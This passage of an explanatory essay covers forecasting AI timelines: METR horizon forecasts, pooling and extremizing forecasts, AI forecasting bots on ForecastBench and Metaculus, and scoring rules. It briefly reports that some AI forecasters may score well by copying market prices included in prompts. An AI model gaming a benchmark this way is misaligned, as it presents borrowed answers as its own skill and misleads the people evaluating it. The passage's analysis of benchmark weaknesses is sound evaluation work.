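A year earlier, many forecasts were instead moving later. Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and his own date was now around 2030. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the project's new model, published in December 2025, forecast superintelligence in 2034. During 2025 and 2026, Metaculus users also pushed back their date for "weakly general AI", a less demanding milestone.

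Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took Kokotajlo's change of forecast as proof that human-level AI was not coming during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That conclusion was too strong, because someone whose median is 2030 may well give a 20% or 30% chance to the years before 2029. Readers of the new forecasts could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the event will happen before 2028, when a 35% to 65% chance that it will also means a 35% to 65% chance that it won't.

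A predicted date can also move later without any bad news. If an event has a constant 3% chance of happening each month, the median wait is about 23 months, however long people have already waited. The median date then moves one month later with each month that passes without the event. Forecasters have become more pessimistic only if their date moves later faster than this, and they have become more optimistic if it stays the same for a year in which the event doesn't happen.

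### Writing down in advance what would change her mind

Once a result is known, a forecaster can almost always argue that her favourite scenario predicted it. She can prevent this by filling in and dating the table of June results on 1 December. The table should also give the likelihood, under each scenario, that METR publishes no new horizon, which could mean that models have stopped improving or that METR has run out of long enough tasks.

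Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is a good example of such a commitment, made months before METR's report. Its author promised to shorten their timelines radically on learning that AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. This meant that Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having staff who, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. In October's polls, staff put their productivity gain at 12 times, but that impression doesn't meet the condition. If the condition had been only that staff report a fourfold gain, the polls would have triggered a large change in the author's timelines on evidence that METR considered very weak.

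The most useful conditions are those for which the rival readings imply different results. If METR is right and the speed-up holds steady, Anthropic's index should gain by November 2027 about as much as it would have gained in two years at the old pace. On Ord's reading, it should gain about 1.4 years' worth. A forecaster could decide now to halve her odds on "faster" if the gain is below 1.5 years' worth, and to double them if OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research work rises from 16 minutes to over an hour. She should also choose the review dates now, so that she doesn't look for a reason to revise her odds each time a new model makes the news.

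## Combining several forecasts and scoring the result

The forecaster gives METR a 27.5% chance of publishing a qualifying horizon within a year. Someone convinced by Naam's evidence would say about 16%, and someone who expects AI to speed up its own development would say about 42%. A manager who respects all three has to combine their forecasts into one before she can plan with it. In a few years, she may also want to know whose forecasts were most accurate.

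### Two kinds of average

Suppose two people forecast the running question's original three answers:

| | Within one year | In the second year | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Second person | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Rescaled geometric mean | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Statisticians call the plain average the linear pool. For the geometric mean, the manager multiplies the two probabilities for each answer and takes the square root, which gives 0.200, 0.490 and 0.245. These add up to 0.935, so she divides each by 0.935 to get the logarithmic pool.

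The two methods differ most when somebody gives an answer zero probability. If the first person had put nothing on "within one year", the plain average would still be 20%, but the geometric mean would be zero, and would stay zero even if 99 other people thought that answer likely. Tiny probabilities have a similar effect. If nine people give an event 10% and a tenth gives it one in a million, the plain average is 9% and the geometric mean is 3.4%.

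Letting one forecaster veto an answer makes sense if that forecaster really knows what will happen. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always knows the next day's weather and says 0% or 100%, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on rainy days their plain average is 75%, while the geometric mean gives 100%. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), earlier researchers had shown that the plain average is generally underconfident on yes-or-no questions.

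Nobody knows METR's future results in that way, so a zero on the running question is more likely to be a mistake, and the plain average is safer. A median also limits the effect of one extreme answer. Metaculus uses medians to combine forecasts on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, rescaling the multiple-choice medians to add up to 100%. For numeric questions, it averages the distributions.

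The evidence doesn't clearly favour either the plain average or the geometric mean. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* quotes a 1993 judgment that simple averages work as well as more complex methods or better. For the three forecasts of 27.5%, 16% and 42%, the plain average is about 28% and the geometric mean about 27%, so the choice makes little difference to the manager.

Her choice of forecasters can matter far more. Metaculus runs tournaments for forecasting bots built on language models, and compares teams of these bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for a team of the ten best bots and −12.08 for a team of all 274. In the spring tournament, the best bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Adding a few good bots probably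 helped, though the differences were noisy, and adding many weak ones clearly hurt.

### Pushing an average towards the extremes

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin to show why an average of forecasts can be too cautious. The coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two people each see one flip land heads, so each gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and by Laplace's rule the right forecast is 3/4. Averaging the two forecasts gives 2/3 in either case.

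Extremizing corrects for this by moving the combined forecast further from 50%. The usual method multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a number above 1. In the coin example, the odds have to go from 2:1 to 3:1, which takes a multiplier of about 1.6.

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a formula of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it did better than several common ways of averaging. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best possible combination, because it doesn't combine the separate information behind them. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, for a close relative of the logarithmic pool, slight extremizing is more likely to help than to harm.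 For forecasts of quantities, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that extremizing by a fixed factor can beat plain averaging.

These proofs assume that forecasters use their information well and don't all have the same information. But people who forecast METR's results mostly read the same reports, and people who forecast AI are often overconfident, as Carlini's exercise showed. Both are reasons not to adjust the average of their forecasts.

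With more than two answers, extremizing also depends on how the list divides the future. One method raises each probability to a power and rescales the results. With a power of 1.5, the geometric mean in the table becomes 16%, 62% and 22%. If the list split the second year into two equally likely halves, the same method would give that year a total of 54% instead of 62%. Satopää and Ungar recommend moving away from the forecast someone would make without any special information. This avoids the problem, but people would disagree about what that forecast is for the running question.

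### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions. Suppose each person's forecast of a waiting time contains two independent errors, each typically six months. One comes from a trend they all rely on, and the other is specific to that person. A single forecast is typically off by about 8.5 months, the average of ten by 6.3, and the average of a thousand by 6.0. Asking more people who rely on the same trend can't bring the typical error below six months.

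The manager's three forecasts have this problem because they weight the four scenarios differently but use the same table for what happens in each. If that table left out a delay at METR, all three probabilities would be too high, and the forecasters' disagreement about the pace of progress wouldn't reveal the error. Extremizing could make the error worse by adding unjustified confidence.

The remedy is to find people who work from different evidence. Naam's figures from companies' own research are useful even to someone who doubts them, because they don't come from METR's tasks. Bot builders use the same idea. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring tournament, included xAI's Grok because its errors correlated weakly with those of the other models.

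### AI systems as forecasters

A forecasting bot usually combines a general language model with a program that guides its research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which one bot started three subagents, read news and scientific sources, and took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Bots like this could add quick forecasts to the manager's pool if they are accurate enough.

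ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about real events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model. By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI led the table, and the institute found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and that of superforecasters (p = 0.41). The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't show that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, because a test with few questions may miss a real difference.

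Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, with little updating, although teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the old baseline is a weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

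Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the prompt includes their current price or forecast, so a bot could do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None of the 527 was demonstrably more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and the superforecasters had also seen the price.

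Dominus also compared runs of ForecastBench's own simple models with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have earned 70.9. These models lack the research tools of the leading systems, so the comparison doesn't show how Cassi's system would do without the price. But it is a good reason for the manager to test any bot on questions that have no market price before she relies on it.

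The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest for people and bots. A bot won it for the first time in September 2026, and other bots came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks bots are now close to the best human forecasters, but he warns in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that results like these are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

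Metaculus's team matches are a stricter test. The bot team scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, but the evidence as a whole supports treating the best bots as nearly equal to very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

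Bots have been less dependable when they have to keep several probabilities consistent. De Neufville says they now understand that probabilities add up to 100% but still sometimes misapply probability. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues asked models sets of logically related questions and measured how much a trader could earn from contradictions in the answers. Models with more consistent answers also tended to be more accurate. In the spring tournament, the bot team scored worst on multiple-choice questions (−5.02), but there were only nine. Anyone who asks a bot to divide probability among scenarios should check that the answers add up to 100% and ask about the same periods in a different format.

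### Why a good record may not carry over to AI progress

Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Several of the earlier forecasts were clear misses, but this one is not yet, because OpenAI's claimed solution still awaits formal validation.

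Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the case at hand. This works well for elections and interest rates. If the past is a poor guide to AI, it may work badly there, and people who reason from a general idea, such as steady gains from more computing power, may do better. Some experts reply that forecasters' misses on AI amount to one large error, because AI's abilities rise together, and that forecasters shouldn't expect it to repeat. We can't tell from the record so far who is right. Either way, a bot's success on hundreds of ordinary questions is weak evidence of whether it shares that error.

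Telling a bot to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the bot raises its estimates for every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. Asking a conditional question, such as "If METR's figure doubles by June, how likely is a qualifying horizon by December?", may not work either. About a year earlier, the institute had found that bots did significantly worse on such questions. It is now testing them with a strategy game, because researchers can replay a game from the same point, change one thing and see what follows.

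The running question is therefore hard for bots, because it concerns AI progress, may take years to resolve, and requires conditional reasoning. A bot can still help by finding an overlooked METR announcement, but its probability deserves no more weight than that of a careful human who has read the same sources.

### Three scoring rules

Once METR publishes a qualifying horizon, or the last deadline passes, a scoring rule can grade the forecasts. Three are common:

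- The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the truth, which is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.
- The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the answer that came true. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores.
- The ranked probability score is for answers that have an order, such as periods. At each boundary between periods, it takes the probability that the event would have happened by then, and squares its gap from the truth. It then adds up the squares, so lower is better.

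For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score adds the squared errors of the probabilities given to "yes" and "no". These two squared errors are always equal, so many organisations count only one. Always answering 50% then scores 0.25 rather than 0.5, so readers need to know which version a source uses to interpret its scores.

All three rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a rule penalized her by the absolute difference between her probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believed an event had a 70% chance and said so, her expected penalty would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she said 100%, it would be only 0.30.

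Squaring the gap removes the reward for exaggerating. If she believes the chance is p and reports q, her expected penalty for one square is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The same applies to every answer on a longer list, so the Brier score is proper. The ranked score is proper too, because it adds up penalties of this kind for a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Will it happen by 1 December 2027?"

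Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes the probability of "yes" is p and reports q has an expected score of p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q). As q increases, this rises until q reaches p and then falls, so she again does best by reporting p. The same holds with several answers, because moving a little probability from one to another can raise her expected score only if the ratio between their reported probabilities differs from the ratio she believes.

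A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts in a contest where only first place earns a prize. A forecaster in the middle of the field may exaggerate her forecasts because doing so can raise her chance of winning, even though it lowers her expected score.

### The running question's scores

The forecaster gave the five periods probabilities of 2.5%, 25%, 38.25%, 20.25% and 14%. If METR first publishes a qualifying horizon after 12 to 24 months, the five squared errors in her Brier score are 0.0006, 0.0625, 0.3813, 0.0410 and 0.0196, which add up to 0.505. Her logarithmic score is ln(0.3825), or −0.96.

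For the ranked score, she adds up her probabilities to get the chance of a result by each of the four boundaries: 2.5%, 27.5%, 65.75% and 86%. The result came between the second and third boundaries, so the true values are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The squared gaps between her probabilities and the true values are 0.0006, 0.0756, 0.1173 and 0.0196, which add up to 0.213.

Someone who gave every period 20% would score 0.80, −1.61 and 0.40, so the forecaster wins under all three rules. Other outcomes would be less kind to her:

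| Period that comes true | Brier | Logarithmic | Ranked | Ranked, for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 6 months | 1.22 | −3.69 | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| 6 to 12 months | 0.77 | −1.39 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 12 to 24 months | 0.505 | −0.96 | 0.213 | 0.40 |
| 24 to 60 months | 0.87 | −1.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Later, never or no comparable figure | 0.99 | −1.97 | 1.25 | 1.20 |

Splitting the probability equally among the scenarios always gives a Brier score of 0.80. By her own probabilities, her expected score is 0.73, which is better, but she has a 37% chance of scoring worse than 0.80. A single question therefore can't show whether her work improved on an equal split.

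### When a near miss should count

Suppose METR publishes the figure after 18 months. One person gave 80% to "6 to 12 months" and 20% to "12 to 24 months". Another gave 80% to "within 6 months" and 20% to "12 to 24 months". The first was much closer, but both get a Brier score of 1.28 and a logarithmic score of −1.61. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the true answer. The Brier score also depends on how the rest is spread, but not on the order of the periods. The ranked rule accounts for order, so the first person scores 0.64 and the second 1.28, because the second also put 80% on publication within six months.

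Credit for near misses is useful when a small error does less harm than a large one. A firm that expects capable agents in November and gets them in January can usually adjust. Such credit makes no sense for a question about which company will develop the first qualifying model, because companies have no natural order. It also doesn't suit someone who has to sign a contract that expires on 1 December 2027. For her, a result a week after that date is as bad as one two years later, so she should score only the forecast probability of a result by that date.

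The last period on the forecaster's list doesn't suit the ranked score well because it includes "no comparable figure". If METR stopped publishing horizons in 2028, the ranked score would count that as an extremely late result. The logarithmic score doesn't have this problem, so publishing both scores is sensible for the running question.

### What a small probability costs

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI won gold, so their logarithmic scores are −3.77 and −2.45. If AI had failed, the scores would have been −0.02 and −0.09.

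Under the natural-log score, the person at 2.3% gains only about 0.07 over the person at 8.6% each time such an event doesn't happen, and loses 1.32 when one does. It takes about 20 non-events to make up for one surprise. The Brier score, counted as one squared error per question, has a maximum penalty, so the gap after a surprise is much smaller, with scores of 0.95 and 0.84.

A forecast of zero for an event that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Some tournaments and bot builders therefore set a minimum probability. The logarithmic score's harshness suits a forecaster whose readers might ignore a risk she calls negligible. The Brier score is better when one typing error shouldn't ruin a long record. On the running question, the forecaster would score −3.69 if the result came within six months. If she gave a tenth of her scenario weight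 to surprises, her probability would be 4.3% and she would score −3.15. Her score would be only slightly worse if the surprise never came.

### Scoring before the answer is known

The forecaster may have to wait until December 2031 for her final score, but she can calculate parts of it earlier. If METR has published no qualifying horizon by 1 June 2027, she scores ln(0.975), or −0.025, because she gave a longer wait a probability of 97.5%. If there is still none by the next deadline, she adds −0.296, and if one is published in the following year, she adds −0.639. The total is −0.96, the same logarithmic score as before. She can compare each part with other people's as soon as its deadline passes.

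She can also forecast related events that will resolve sooner, such as how much METR's record grows by June. A poor result would be a useful warning, but a good one is less informative about the later periods, because someone can read the current trend correctly and still be wrong about when it ends.

A forecaster can run consistency checks, such as comparing her list of dates with her list of levels, before any outcome is known. Passing them is weak evidence that a forecast is good, because one that gives every scenario the same probability would also pass.

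When a question may not resolve for decades, organisers can pay people for predicting other forecasters' answers. In reciprocal scoring, two groups work separately on the same question, and each person's reward depends on how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she can't talk to the other group and expects its members to be careful and well informed, her best guess at their answer may be close to her best guess at the truth.

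The incentive fails when a forecaster thinks she knows better than the other group. Suppose she believes the chance of a qualifying horizon within two years is 66% but expects the other group's median to be 40%. Under a squared penalty, she would expect to lose 0.068 by reporting 66% and nothing by reporting 40%. She therefore expects to score better by withholding information that could correct a shared error. LEAP's question about other panelists had a similar weakness, since a panelist could expect rapid progress and still predict that few others would recognise it.

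LEAP's median forecasts of METR's highest 80% horizon for the end of 2026 were all between 3 and 3.5 hours, which soon looked too low. A reciprocal score would have rewarded anyone who wrote 3.4 hours and penalised someone who expected 6. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking each person for both her own forecast and the one she expects others to give, and by keeping the first until it can be scored against METR's figures.
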